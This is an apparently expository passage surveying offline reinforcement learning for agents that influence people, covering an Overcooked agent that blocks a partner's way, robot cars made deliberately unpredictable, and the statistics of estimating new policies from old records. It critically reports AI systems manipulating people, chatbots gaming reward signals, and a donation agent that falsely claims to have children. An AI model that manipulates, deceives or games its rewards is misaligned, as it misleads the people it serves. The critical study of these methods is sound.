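Their explanation is that neural networks learn more effectively when one part models the partner and another learns how to influence her. This is plausible given only 24,000 recorded steps per kitchen. A policy with raw memory has to learn which parts of the history matter from the score alone, and points are rare. The encoder gets feedback at every step because it tries to predict each of the partner's moves.

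The comparison with offline LILI is harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues had to adapt the method to their setting, and their version updates its estimate less often than the new method and lacks the steadiness penalty, so its lower score could be due to either difference or both.

### Whether the partner changed her plan

As in the first experiment, a higher score could come from the agent's own cooking, and average scores alone don't rule this out. One way to check would be to pair each agent with a scripted partner that always takes onions, whatever the agent does. An agent that was simply a better cook should keep at least part of its advantage with this partner. If the advantage vanished, that would suggest the gain came from how the human partners responded to the agent.

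Such a control would be less helpful in showing what kind of response people made. One partner might conclude that tomatoes are better and keep using them. Another might still want onions, find the way blocked, and take a tomato because it is the only ingredient she can reach. Both would raise the score, and the scripted partner would do neither, so a low score beside her would be consistent with either explanation. (Whether blocking someone's path is coercive is a separate matter.)

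A different script, in which the partner takes the nearest ingredient within reach and has no memory of earlier trips, would help to separate them. If the agent gained as much with this partner as with people, physical obstruction would be enough to explain the result. A simpler test would be to make the agent stop blocking halfway through a game and count how often the human partner went back to the onions.

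The available descriptions of play give some support to the idea that people's behaviour changed in a way that outlasted the blocking. In the game that Hong and colleagues illustrate, the agent stepped aside once its partner appeared to be going for the tomatoes, and Science News reports that the agent blocked the onions repeatedly until people eventually left them alone. If people were only avoiding an obstacle, the agent would have to block about as many trips late in the game as early on. A fall in the number of blocks while tomato use stayed high would be good evidence that people had changed their plan, but one illustrated game and a general description can't establish that pattern.

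### Influence after repeated meetings

Even a partner who changes her plan may change it again once she understands how the agent behaves. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, studied this problem with cars and drones. They define influence by comparison with a starting point, in which the robot follows some initial policy and the human follows a baseline policy. A new robot policy is influential if it meets two conditions:

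- The robot's expected total reward is higher than under its initial policy.
- The human follows a policy different from the baseline when interacting with it.

This definition uses the robot's reward, so influence can count even if it leaves the person worse off. The definition also doesn't require the person's new behaviour to continue after the robot stops. An agent that gets more tomato soup by standing in front of the onions would meet it whether its partner had changed her plan or was just walking round an obstacle.

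Sagheb and colleagues first measured how well an existing method kept influencing people over repeated meetings. Their simulated car treated each meeting as a separate game in which it moved first and the human made the best reply, much as in the 2016 driving research. The car earned reward for slowing the human driver, while participants scored points for getting further along the road. Each participant met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

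The 45 online participants watched the start of each meeting and chose whether to yield or pass. They yielded less often at the end than at the beginning, except at the roundabout, where they rarely yielded even at the beginning. Another 10 people drove with a steering wheel and pedals. In all three settings, they got further in their last meeting than in their first. Practice at the controls probably doesn't explain this, because they had already driven without the robot until they consistently reached expert-level scores. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), an earlier paper from the project, reported the same decline.

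### Modelling how people adapt

The car's model assumed that drivers would always react to a merge in the same way. Sagheb and colleagues' framework adds a second hidden quantity, φ, which represents the rule by which a person changes strategy:

$$z'=g_s(s,a_R,a_H,z,\phi),\qquad \phi'=g_l(s,a_R,a_H,\phi)$$

Here *a*<sub>R</sub> and *a*<sub>H</sub> are the actions of the robot and the human. The function *g*<sub>s</sub> describes short-term changes, and *g*<sub>l</sub> describes long-term ones. A driver's strategy *z* might be defensive or aggressive. At first, her rule φ might be to become defensive when the robot car merges in front of her. After several merges, she might switch to the opposite rule and speed up to stop it from merging.

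Sagheb and colleagues list the kitchen agent among the methods that ignore this second kind of change. Its estimate can follow a partner who switches from onions to tomatoes, but its predictions of how she will react to being blocked come from the records and do not change during use. If she learned to wait until the agent moved away, the agent would handle this well only if someone in the records had done something similar.

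The full framework is a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the robot can see part of the state and must infer the rest. The robot sees where everyone is, keeps a probability distribution over *z* and φ, and updates it after each human action. It can also choose an action partly to learn how the person will react. Sagheb and colleagues show that existing latent-strategy methods simplify this framework in two ways. The methods hold φ constant, and they act as if the hidden values will be known at the next step, which removes any reason to test the person now. These simplifications are useful because solving the full problem becomes infeasible as the number of possible states and actions grows.

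In the first test with people, 11 participants each crossed a drone's path 25 times with each of two controllers. One controller used the older game-based method. The other was an approximation of the new framework that gave the drone extra reward for keeping the person uncertain about the drone's goal. In practice, it switched at random between giving way early and giving way only when the person was close. With this controller, the drone spent less time backing away, which the researchers used as their measure of successful influence. The older method's influence seemed to fade, but the difference between its first and last eight crossings was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

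In the second test, twenty people using the driving simulator encountered each of three controllers 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The controllers were the older method, the same method with random noise added to its actions, and a close approximation of the full framework. The framework held drivers back more than the other two in both settings. It also had fewer collisions than both at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy version on the highway. Participants rated the framework's car as harder to predict than the other two, so the effect did not come from random noise alone.

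Sustained influence over 30 meetings is a substantial improvement on the earlier decline, but the result is probably less certain than the statistics suggest. The main tests on the driving data have 599 degrees of freedom, as 600 separate observations would give, but the data came from only 20 people. Repeated meetings with the same driver are not independent, and a test that treats them as independent will produce p-values that are too small.

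Sagheb and colleagues compared their framework with a latent-strategy method like the kitchen agent's only in simulation, not in their studies with people. Over 100 meetings in each of three tasks, their framework influenced the simulated people more often, but the researchers had written the rules for how those people changed. The result shows that tracking φ helps when people change in the assumed way, but not how quickly a real cook would stop responding to the agent in front of the onions.

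### The price of staying unpredictable

The drone and the car kept their influence partly by being hard to anticipate, which people may dislike. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), a later driving study by several of the same researchers, examined this drawback. Thirty people drove in a simulator while a robot car tried to merge in front of them, 20 times with each of three controllers. The transparent controller made it clear that the car intended to accommodate the driver. The unpredictable one was designed to keep the driver unsure whether the car would yield. The third switched between these modes, becoming unpredictable if it had succeeded in fewer than 60% of the last five merges or if the driver seemed to expect it to yield.

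Drivers made the most progress against the transparent car, and they exploited it more as the meetings went on. The switching car held them back about as well as the unpredictable one. Participants then rated the cars on scales from 1 to 7.

| Median rating | Transparent | Switching | Unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

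Switching recovered some trust, but the median rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale, and drivers felt as tense as they did beside the unpredictable car. It is unclear how much of the distrust came from unpredictability, because the transparent car was also the most accommodating, and people may have trusted it because it let them go first. A car that merged both assertively and predictably would have separated these explanations, but participants did not encounter one.

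Mun and colleagues tested such a car in simulation and found that it had no more influence than the accommodating one. They conclude that predictability is what matters. However, this result follows largely from their assumption about the simulated driver, which they programmed to become cautious when unsure about the robot and aggressive after a period of certainty.

In all these driving experiments, the robot gained by holding the human back, so the driver had good reason to resist. But in the kitchen, both players share the points. A partner who works out why the agent is blocking the onions can fetch tomatoes without further prompting. The agent would then need to influence the partner less from one game to the next, which would be a success.

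However, people may respond less over time even when interests are shared. *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025) describes a robot that prompted people to stand up and be active during a break. In the second session, fewer people stood up immediately and fewer stayed active throughout. The researchers suggest two explanations, neither of which requires a conflict over the goal. The novelty may have worn off, perhaps because people realised that the robot gave no feedback, or people may have felt less obliged to be polite to a familiar robot.

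A cook might ignore a helpful agent because she has grown used to it. Hong and colleagues' games lasted only 400 steps, too short to show whether she would learn to prefer tomatoes or to ignore the agent. Researchers could have her play dozens of games with the same agent to see how her response changes, then a few with a partner who never blocks the onions to see whether she still chooses tomatoes.

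## Predicting from old records how people will respond to a new policy

Playing dozens of games with an agent takes a person many hours, so designers try to predict from existing records how people will respond to a new policy before anyone interacts with it. The prediction can fail if the records lack the relevant reactions, if an unrecorded cause affected both the actions and the results, if the estimate is based on too few records, or if people's goals change once they have the system's help.

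### Which reactions the records contain

Records cover a policy if they contain the actions it will choose, in the same situations and with the same kinds of people. The total number of records is a poor measure of coverage. A health programme could have a million records of reminders but none of a 7 a.m. reminder to somebody who had just worked a night shift. The learner would still give that reminder a Q-value, based on how other people reacted to reminders at that hour.

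Small sets of records can also miss whole kinds of people. In the second experiment by Hong and colleagues, the 20 games for each kitchen show how at most 20 uninformed partners reacted to steering. Suppose one person in 20 gives up on the game when somebody blocks their way. There is then a 36% chance that a kitchen's records contain no such person, and a 60% chance that the ten people in the live test include none. With 100 recorded partners, the chance that the records contain none falls to 0.6%.

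In *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) dealt with this problem in a college probability course. They used records from five semesters to choose teaching policies for students in the sixth, with 1,288 students in all. The researchers grouped students by what was known at the start of the course and chose a policy for each group. They report that this improved learning outcomes by 208% compared with selection rules that instructors wrote, and by 136% compared with existing selection methods.

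One of the groups contained only 45 students. The researchers trained a model on each group's records and used it to generate synthetic ones. Synthetic records can fill gaps between the real examples, but the model learns only from the students in the group. If none of the 45 ever stopped working after a run of hard problems, the model has no basis for generating a student who does.

A designer can check coverage by counting the records for each combination of action, situation and kind of person. The designer can only count by distinctions in the records, and even high counts do not show why people acted as they did.

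### When an unrecorded cause affects both the action and the result

Suppose a coach sends exercise reminders to 400 of 500 motivated people and to 100 of 500 unmotivated ones. With or without a reminder, 60% of the motivated people and 20% of the unmotivated people exercise.

| | Motivated | Unmotivated | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 240 of 400 (60%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 260 of 500 (52%) |
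| No reminder | 60 of 100 (60%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

If the records leave out motivation, a designer can see only the last column. It shows that 52% of people exercised with a reminder and 28% without one, even though the reminder has no effect. The rates differ because most of the people who got reminders were already motivated. The designer would therefore predict that 52% of people would exercise if everyone got a reminder, but only 40% would.

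Motivation is a confounder here, a cause that influences both the action and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that when such a cause is missing from the records, the link between action and reward no longer reflects the effect of the action. If the coach had noted who was motivated, the designer could have compared people within the motivated and unmotivated groups and found no difference.

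More records would not help, since a million people in the same proportions would show the same gap. CQL's penalty on rare actions would not help either. The coach reminded half the people, so the penalty is the same for reminding and not reminding, and the false 24-point advantage remains. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) also concludes that values learned with CQL cannot handle hidden confounders.

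The error can also hide a real benefit. Suppose the coach mostly reminds people who are struggling, 400 of the unmotivated and 100 of the motivated, and each reminder raises the chance of exercising by 10 percentage points. In the records, 38% of people would exercise with a reminder and 52% without, so a system trained on them would learn to stop sending reminders even though they work.

Records of people working together are especially prone to this, because people respond to each other in ways that aren't recorded. If cooks tended to leave plates beside partners who had just looked up, and the records contained only positions and objects, the agent would attribute to the plate an effect that was partly due to the partner's attention.

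### Using the previous turn to correct for private information

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Human-Guided Human-Machine Interaction with Private Information* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) proposes a correction for records in which two players take turns towards a common goal. In the version published in *Management Science*, the players are a human and a machine that might recommend videos, and the records lack the human's private information. The method treats the human's previous action as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects the machine's next choice but is unrelated to the hidden cause.

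Suppose a coach reminds 50% of the people who answered yesterday's message and 10% of those who did not. If the two groups are equally motivated today, and answering has no other effect on exercise, any difference in how often they exercise comes from the reminders. If a reminder raises a person's chance of exercising by 10 percentage points, the exercise rate will be 4 points higher in the group that answered, because the share of people reminded is 40 points higher. Dividing 4 by 0.4 recovers the 10-point effect without anyone measuring motivation.

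This simple division fails if answering a message itself makes someone more likely to exercise. Ordinary instrumental-variable methods rule out such a direct effect, but Fu and colleagues consider it likely when people and machines take turns, so they include it in their model. Write *Y* for the outcome, *A* for the reminder, *B* for the previous answer and *V* for the private information. Leaving out the recorded variables, the model for one decision is

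$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A,B,V]=\theta_A(V)\,A+\theta_B(V)\,B+\theta_{AB}(V)\,AB+\theta_0(V)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid B,V]=\alpha_B(V)\,B+\alpha_0(V)$$

The first line gives the reminder, the answer and the combination of the two their own effects on exercise. The second describes how the coach decides. Fu and colleagues derive three equations from which the records can give the average of each effect over *V*, provided that the equations have a unique solution. They then extend the method to many turns and choose policies using cautious estimates, much as CQL does. The method relies on these assumptions:

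- **Relevance.** The person's previous action affects what the coach does next.
- **Independence.** Given the recorded situation, her previous action is unrelated to her present private information.
- **No memory.** Her private information at each turn does not depend on the past, given what the records contain about the present.
- **Orthogonality.** Private information may change how well reminders work and how the coach decides, but these changes must not be correlated.

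Orthogonality allows for the confounding in the reminder example, where motivation can raise both the chance of exercising, θ₀, and the chance of getting a reminder, α₀. The assumption fails if reminders work better on motivated people, because θ<sub>A</sub> and α₀ then rise together. It may well fail for records of skilled coaching, because a skilled coach will try to send reminders to the people who benefit most from them.

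The assumption about memory is a bigger obstacle for a system meant to change habits. Fu and colleagues argue that the previous action is independent of the present private information because the action happens first. But someone who is motivated today was probably motivated yesterday, which may be why she answered yesterday's message. Habits and plans also persist. The method suits private information that is new at each turn, such as whether a phone call has just interrupted her.

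Fu and colleagues prove that the learned policies converge to the best ones if the assumptions hold, and the published version adds a simulation study. Neither the proof nor the simulation shows that the assumptions hold for real people. Of the four assumptions, only relevance is easy to check in the records.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

If no instrument is available, a designer can still ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the marginal sensitivity model, which *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) uses, a number Λ limits how far hidden causes can multiply or divide the odds of receiving the action. The coach's overall odds of sending a reminder were even. They were 4 to 1 for motivated people and 1 to 4 for unmotivated people, so the true Λ is 4. Applied to the coach's records, the model gives these ranges for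 the share of people who would exercise:

| Λ | If everyone got a reminder | If nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden cause) | 52% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 43–60% | 23–35% |
| 2 | 39–64% | 21–42% |
| 4 | 33–70% | 18–55% |

With Λ at 1.5, reminders look useful even in the worst case, but with Λ at 2 the ranges overlap and the records no longer show whether reminders help. The designer can't tell from the records which row applies, so she has to choose Λ from what she knows about how the coach worked.

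The ranges widen quickly when a hidden cause acts repeatedly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes demonstrations that apply a similar bound to sepsis treatment and to a trial for autistic children. Comparisons between policies remained informative up to a bound above 5 when the hidden cause affected a single decision, but only up to about 1.5 when it affected every decision. A system that influences people over many steps is closer to the second case.

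### Estimating a policy's score without running it

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would score. One method, importance weighting, counts a record more heavily if the new policy is more likely than the old one to produce it. The weight of a recorded step is the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's probability of taking it.

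Suppose a different coach flipped a coin each day to decide whether to send a reminder. In 100 records, 30 of the 50 people with reminders exercised, and so did 20 of the 50 without. The new policy would send reminders 90% of the time. Each record with a reminder gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each record without one gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is

$$\frac{30\times1.8+20\times0.2}{100}=0.58$$

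So we should expect 58% of people to exercise under the new policy. The coverage problem also applies here, because if the old policy never took an action that the new one takes, calculating the weight requires dividing by zero and the method cannot be used.

Over several steps, the weights multiply, so a ten-day record with a reminder every day has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. The new policy sends ten reminders in a row 35% of the time, but the coin produces such a run only once in 1,024 records. With 1,000 records, about a third of the estimate depends on roughly one person. If she exercised every day, the policy looks excellent. If the records include nobody like her, the estimate has no data on what happens in about a third of cases under the new policy.

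The effective sample size measures this loss as the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision. In this example, it shrinks by a factor of about 1.64 for each day, so 1,000 one-day records have an effective sample size of about 610, and 1,000 ten-day records about 7. In a game of *Overcooked* with 400 steps, it would shrink by a factor of about 300 million even if the new policy were so similar to the old one that the factor per step was only 1.05. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of records needed can grow as 2 to the power of the number of steps.

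Other estimators shorten or replace the long product. For each reward, per-decision weighting leaves out later actions, since they could not have caused it. Stationary weighting compares how often the two policies reach each state and action. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, showed that under certain conditions the variance of these methods grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, rather than exponentially. But they also gave a two-step example in which per-decision weighting raised the variance from 0.12 to about 0.24.

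Fitted Q-evaluation learns the new policy's Q-values from the records instead of weighting them. Its estimates vary less, but they depend on the network's extrapolation where there are few records. None of these methods removes confounding. Applied to the first coach's records, importance weighting would again predict that 52% of people would exercise if everyone got a reminder. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that standard estimators cannot separate the effect of an action from that of a hidden cause.

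### Off-policy evaluation in a study of human-robot collaboration

In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation*, Singh, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to choose what information an agent should receive and which reward it should learn from. They first tested the estimators on a simulated lunar lander, where they could run each policy and see its actual score.

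| Policy | Actual score | Importance-weighting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −154 | 53 |
| Average, trained by trial | −113 | 59 |
| Best, trained by trial | 139 | 63 |
| Worst, trained offline | −211 | 59 |
| Average, trained offline | −9 | 65 |
| Best, trained offline | 119 | 68 |

The researchers emphasise that the estimates put the policies in the right order, which is true within each set of three but not across the whole table. Importance weighting rated the worst policy above a random one, and the average offline policy above the best policy. Its estimates were also no use for predicting actual scores, since a policy that scored −211 had an estimate of 59. Fitted Q-evaluation did no better, with every estimate between 9,226 and 9,247. A designer could use such numbers to shortlist policies of the same type, but not to decide whether one is good enough to try on people.

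The human part of the study used fitted Q-evaluation, not importance weighting. Participants did four tasks at once in a NASA simulation, including tracking a target and keeping fuel tanks at the right level, while an agent chose which task to automate. The researchers used records of nine people to compare six sets of inputs and three rewards. The estimate for the best inputs was only 2.4% higher than the estimate for a random policy. They chose an agent that used task information and physiological data such as heart rate.

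Nineteen people then tested the resulting system. Each had one session with a rule-based assistant and one with either the chosen agent or a version that kept learning during use. The chosen agent had the lowest tracking error, and people using it responded to system failures in about 9 seconds, compared with 12 for the rule-based assistant. But it failed at fuel management 10% of the time, while the rule-based assistant failed 5%. A single estimated total can't show such a trade-off. The test also doesn't show that the inputs chosen using the estimates were the right ones, because nobody worked with an agent that used the rejected inputs.

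An accurate estimate of the programmed reward may not reflect what people think of the system. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) therefore estimates outcomes such as patients' ratings, which arrive only at the end of treatment. The method was tested on a treatment for Parkinson's disease and on a tutoring system. For the tutoring system, the researchers compared estimates from 1,148 students' records with the results of 140 later students.

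### People who form new goals

Help can change what people try to do. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) imagine a busy person who always makes a quick breakfast of scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. Once a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she has time to make a vegetable omelette instead, a goal that appears in no record of her old breakfasts.

They write *g*₀ for the goals in the records and *H*(π) for the goals people form when the robot follows policy π. *V*(π, *g*) is the value of what gets done minus the person's effort. Offline evaluation selects the policy that is best for the recorded goals, but the best policy in use takes the new goals into account:

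$$\pi_{\text{off}}=\arg\max_{\pi}V(\pi,g_0),\qquad \pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}V(\pi,H(\pi))$$

If people keep their recorded goals whatever the robot does, *H*(π) equals *g*₀ for every policy. The two formulas are then the same, and offline evaluation is exact. If goals change, the offline choice can do no better than π* and may do worse. Some invented numbers for the breakfast show how:

| What the robot does | Value for the recorded breakfast | Value for the breakfast she then makes |
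|---|---|---|
| Makes toast and hash browns | 10 | 11 |
| Makes toast and chops vegetables | 6 | 15 |

Offline evaluation favours the first policy because chopped vegetables are of little use for the breakfast she makes in the records. Under that policy, she does slightly better than predicted because she makes an omelette, but she would have gained 4 more points under the second policy. The policy chosen offline can therefore seem successful even when another would have been better.

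The word "exact" applies only to the effect of changing goals. The result assumes that the designer knows *V*, so hidden causes and small samples can still spoil the estimate. The robot must also stay in situations that the records cover. And Patel and Chernova go slightly too far in stating that a gap in value appears precisely when people adapt. If toast and hash browns were still the best help for someone making an omelette, her goals would have changed without making the offline choice worse. The result also assumes that people move to goals of higher value to themselves. (Whether a change in what someone wants is itself a harm is a question for later.)

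Patel and Chernova's experiments do not test this result, but they show a large gap between offline evaluation and use. They scored two existing methods for predicting household needs with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the robot's actions that were right with the share of opportunities to help that it took. Against fixed records, the methods scored 0.634 and 0.677. When a language model simulated a person who could accept, undo or redirect the robot's actions, the scores were 0.216 and 0.002, and the second method created more work than it saved.

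The simulated person could start on a planned goal early but could not form new ones. The drop therefore came from the robot's mistakes and people's reactions to them, which moved the household away from the situations in the records. Patel and Chernova leave true goal adaptation to long studies with real people, so the result is still only mathematical, with no measurement of how large the loss is in practice.

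### What a small randomised trial adds

A randomised trial assigns the system by chance, so hidden causes such as motivation are balanced between the groups on average. Suppose the first coach's employer gives reminders to 100 people picked at random and none to another 100. About 40% of each group will exercise. The margin of error on the difference is about 14 points, so the trial has roughly a 93% chance of ruling out the 24-point effect in the records, which no amount of the original records could do.

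A trial of this size can expose large errors, but it is too small to measure small effects well. The employer would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect a 5-point benefit reliably. But if one person in 20 has a particular reaction, a group of 100 people who get reminders would very probably include someone who has it, while the 20 partners in a kitchen's records could easily include no one who does.

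In the trial, participants also respond to the actual policy, including any actions missing from the records, and can adjust their goals while it runs. Researchers can observe that adjustment only until the trial ends. They should assign each person to one condition for the whole trial, because yesterday's reminder may still affect someone who gets none today. If they then stop the reminders and continue recording, they can see whether people keep exercising.

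Testing agents with scripted partners takes less effort than testing them with people, but it answers a narrower question. Hong and colleagues paired the agents from their second experiment with a script that always took onions. All the agents scored about the same, so the new method's lead with people did not come from better solo cooking. Only a randomised comparison group would show how people behave without the agent's influence.

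The trial's records are also useful for later evaluations. If the system chooses some actions at random and stores the probability of each, the designer knows the importance weights exactly, and no private information can have affected those choices.

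## Applying the method to conversation, advice, health prompts and recommendations

Outside *Overcooked*, designers have to work with very different records. A health app can send prompts at random and store the probability of each one, but a conversation log usually contains only what people said. Conversation also involves far more actions, because a chatbot chooses each word from a vocabulary of thousands, compared with the six moves available to a cook in the game.

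### Chatbots that learned from people's reactions

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, trained chatbots on how people had reacted to earlier chatbots. They put more than 40 dialogue models online for people to talk to. After removing profanity and invalid messages, they had 45,179 pairs of a user's message and a bot's response. The state was the conversation so far, and an action was the next word, chosen from a vocabulary of 20,000.

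Users could vote for or against each response but seldom did, so the researchers took the reward from signs of approval in the conversation itself. They calculated 30 candidate rewards and kept those that were higher for responses with upvotes, which ruled out conversation length. Four of the remaining eight depended only on the bot's words, such as whether it asked questions. The others depended on the user's reaction, such as laughter or positive sentiment, or on how similar the bot's words were to the user's.

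Plain offline Q-learning exploited these rewards. When it earned points for asking questions, it asked nothing else and made every sentence as long as possible. To prevent this, the researchers penalised the policy for moving away from a language model that had already learned ordinary conversation:

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\frac{r(s_{t'},a_{t'})}{c}+\log p(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})-\log\pi(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})\right]$$

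Here *p* is the language model's probability for a word, π is the policy's, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. If the language model gives a word a probability of 0.001 and the policy raises it to 0.1, log *p* − log π is about −4.6. The word must then bring about 4.6*c* in extra reward to offset the penalty. This keeps the bot's language realistic, much as CQL's penalty kept the agent in the kitchen close to the recorded moves.

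Eighty people then chatted with the bots and rated them on five 7-point scales. The last column of the table shows how positively people reacted during the chat, in standard deviations from the average.

| Bot | Total rating | Diversity | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model before RL | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| Plain offline Q-learning | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |
| New method, first version | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
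| New method, second version | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |

The new method clearly beat plain Q-learning. It also drew more positive reactions than the language model it started from, but people rated it lower. Jaques and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to repetition. With so few records, the bots seem to have settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

An earlier version of the work, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), reports that all the models trained on these rewards became more cheerful and supportive. People often respond cheerfully to cheerfulness, even in a dull conversation, so a bot could raise its reward by being cheerful without improving the conversation.

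### Rewriting finished conversations

A larger set of conversations would not help if nobody in them had tried a good approach. To address this, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) had language models write new conversations in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*. The team includes the three researchers behind the kitchen agent. Their method relies on the fact that it is easier to see what somebody should have said once you know how the conversation ended.

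They tried it on two tasks. In the first, the agent asks for a donation to Save the Children. The original records are 1,017 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give up to $2, and the reward is the amount given. In the second, the agent offers emotional support. Its records are 1,053 conversations in which people rated their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after, and the reward is the drop in that rating. The method has five steps:

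1. **Find a weak turn.** GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, reads a finished conversation and names three places where the agent could have said something better. The program picks one at random.
2. **Replace it.** GPT-3.5's suggestion takes the place of the original line, and the program discards the rest of the conversation.
3. **Simulate the continuation.** A version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had fine-tuned on 100 of the original conversations writes both sides to the end.
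4. **Score it.** GPT-3.5 compares the new conversation with examples whose rewards are known, and estimates the donation or the final emotion rating. The program drops donation conversations that end without a decision.
5. **Train offline.** The researchers add new conversations until the data are five times their original size. They then train a much smaller language model on them with Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), an offline RL method that, like CQL, is cautious about actions the data do not support.

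In one of the original conversations, a charity worker invited the other person to give any amount. GPT-3.5 suggested mentioning that many donors start with $1 and asking how that sounded. The simulated donor agreed, and the scoring step recorded a $1 donation, although no real person had reacted to the new line.

The trained agent starts from a model that imitates the speakers in the data, π<sub>β</sub>, and favours words that lead to higher rewards:

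$$\hat{\pi}(a\mid s)\propto\hat{\pi}_\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{\alpha\left(\hat{Q}(s,a)-\hat{V}(s)\right)}$$

*V* is the estimated value of the conversation so far. When α is 1, a word whose Q-value is 0.7 above *V* gets about twice the weight it would get from imitation alone. The agent receives a reward only when the conversation ends.

### Results with real and simulated donors

Fifteen people tested the donation agents in conversations of up to ten turns. They could keep any money they did not give away. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to simulate donors in 400 conversations per agent. The table gives the average donation, with the standard deviation in brackets.

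| Agent | Real donors | Simulated donors |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RL with regenerated conversations | $0.57 (0.75) | $0.85 (0.27) |
| Offline RL with conversations GPT-3.5 invented from scratch | $0.52 (0.62) | $0.64 (0.21) |
| GPT-3.5 choosing from a list of strategies | $0.51 (0.40) | $0.40 (0.22) |
| GPT-3.5 searching over strategies | $0.42 (0.45) | $0.35 (0.18) |
| Imitation of the best regenerated conversations | $0.35 (0.52) | $0.51 (0.24) |
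| Imitation of the best original conversations | $0.31 (0.45) | $0.42 (0.15) |

With real donors, the new agent led by 5 cents. Even if every participant talked to every agent three times, the standard error of that difference would be about 15 cents. Detecting a 5-cent lead reliably would take roughly 3,000 conversations per agent. The donations therefore provide little support for the abstract's claim that the approach "greatly outperforms" existing agents in a user study.

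The larger lead with simulated donors is statistically significant. But GPT-3.5 played those donors, and it had also suggested the new lines, continued the conversations and scored them. The agent may have learned what persuades GPT-3.5. Hong and colleagues offer another explanation, that half the simulated donors were unfriendly or sceptical, a larger share than among the participants. In their example conversations, the prompted agents gave up quickly when someone objected, while the new agent tried to answer the objection. Testing the agents on real people who distrust charities would help decide between these explanations.

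The emotional support task gave stronger results. Fifteen people talked to each agent three times and rated the new agent's helpfulness at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the next best. Several of the other agents mostly sympathised, while the new agent suggested things to do. Negative emotion fell by 1.7 points with the new agent and by 1.4 with the next best, but this difference is less certain.

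The donation reward does not depend on whether the agent tells the truth. In one published conversation, the agent told a parent that it had children of its own. In another, it claimed that the charity had provided necessities for "more than 155 children worldwide" in a year, a strangely small number for an international charity. Hong and colleagues suggest that other researchers' work on retrieving facts could reduce such errors.

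### What simulated replies leave out

The training treats a donor's answers in recorded and regenerated conversations the same way, even though the recorded answers are evidence of how a person reacts and the regenerated ones are a language model's guesses.

Suppose a new line would persuade 20% of real donors but persuades 40% of simulated ones. If the line appears in none of the original conversations, the learner trains only on simulated reactions to it, and its estimate will approach 40%. Generating more conversations will make the estimate steadier but no closer to 20%. The caution built into offline RL doesn't help, because ILQL avoids lines that are missing from the data, and regeneration has added this one many times.

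Hong and colleagues found that ordinary language models were too agreeable when they played the other person, so they fine-tuned theirs on real conversations. Another problem is that GPT-3.5 is given the whole conversation when it looks for a weak turn, while the model that writes the continuation is given only what came before the new line. If the donor said she distrusted charities only later in the conversation, the simulated donor may not distrust them, and a line meant for a sceptic is then tried on somebody easier to persuade.

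Simulated people tended to respond like an average user, so the researchers trained a second simulator on the quarter of conversations with the lowest rewards and used it some of the time. This adds difficult donors to the data, though not necessarily in the conversations where the real donor was difficult.

A designer can test part of the simulator by having it continue real conversations from lines that people said, then comparing the simulated donations with the real ones. But this comparison can't show how people would react to new lines, which are the reason for using the method.

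### How persuasive language models are without this training

The agents in that comparison used GPT-3.5, and newer models are much more capable. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared recent models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The preprint appeared in June, and the researchers have since revised it and added a follow-up.

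In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems shifted opinion by about 14 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3 points, and professional canvassers by 6.9. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had outperformed them, the debaters reached 9.7.

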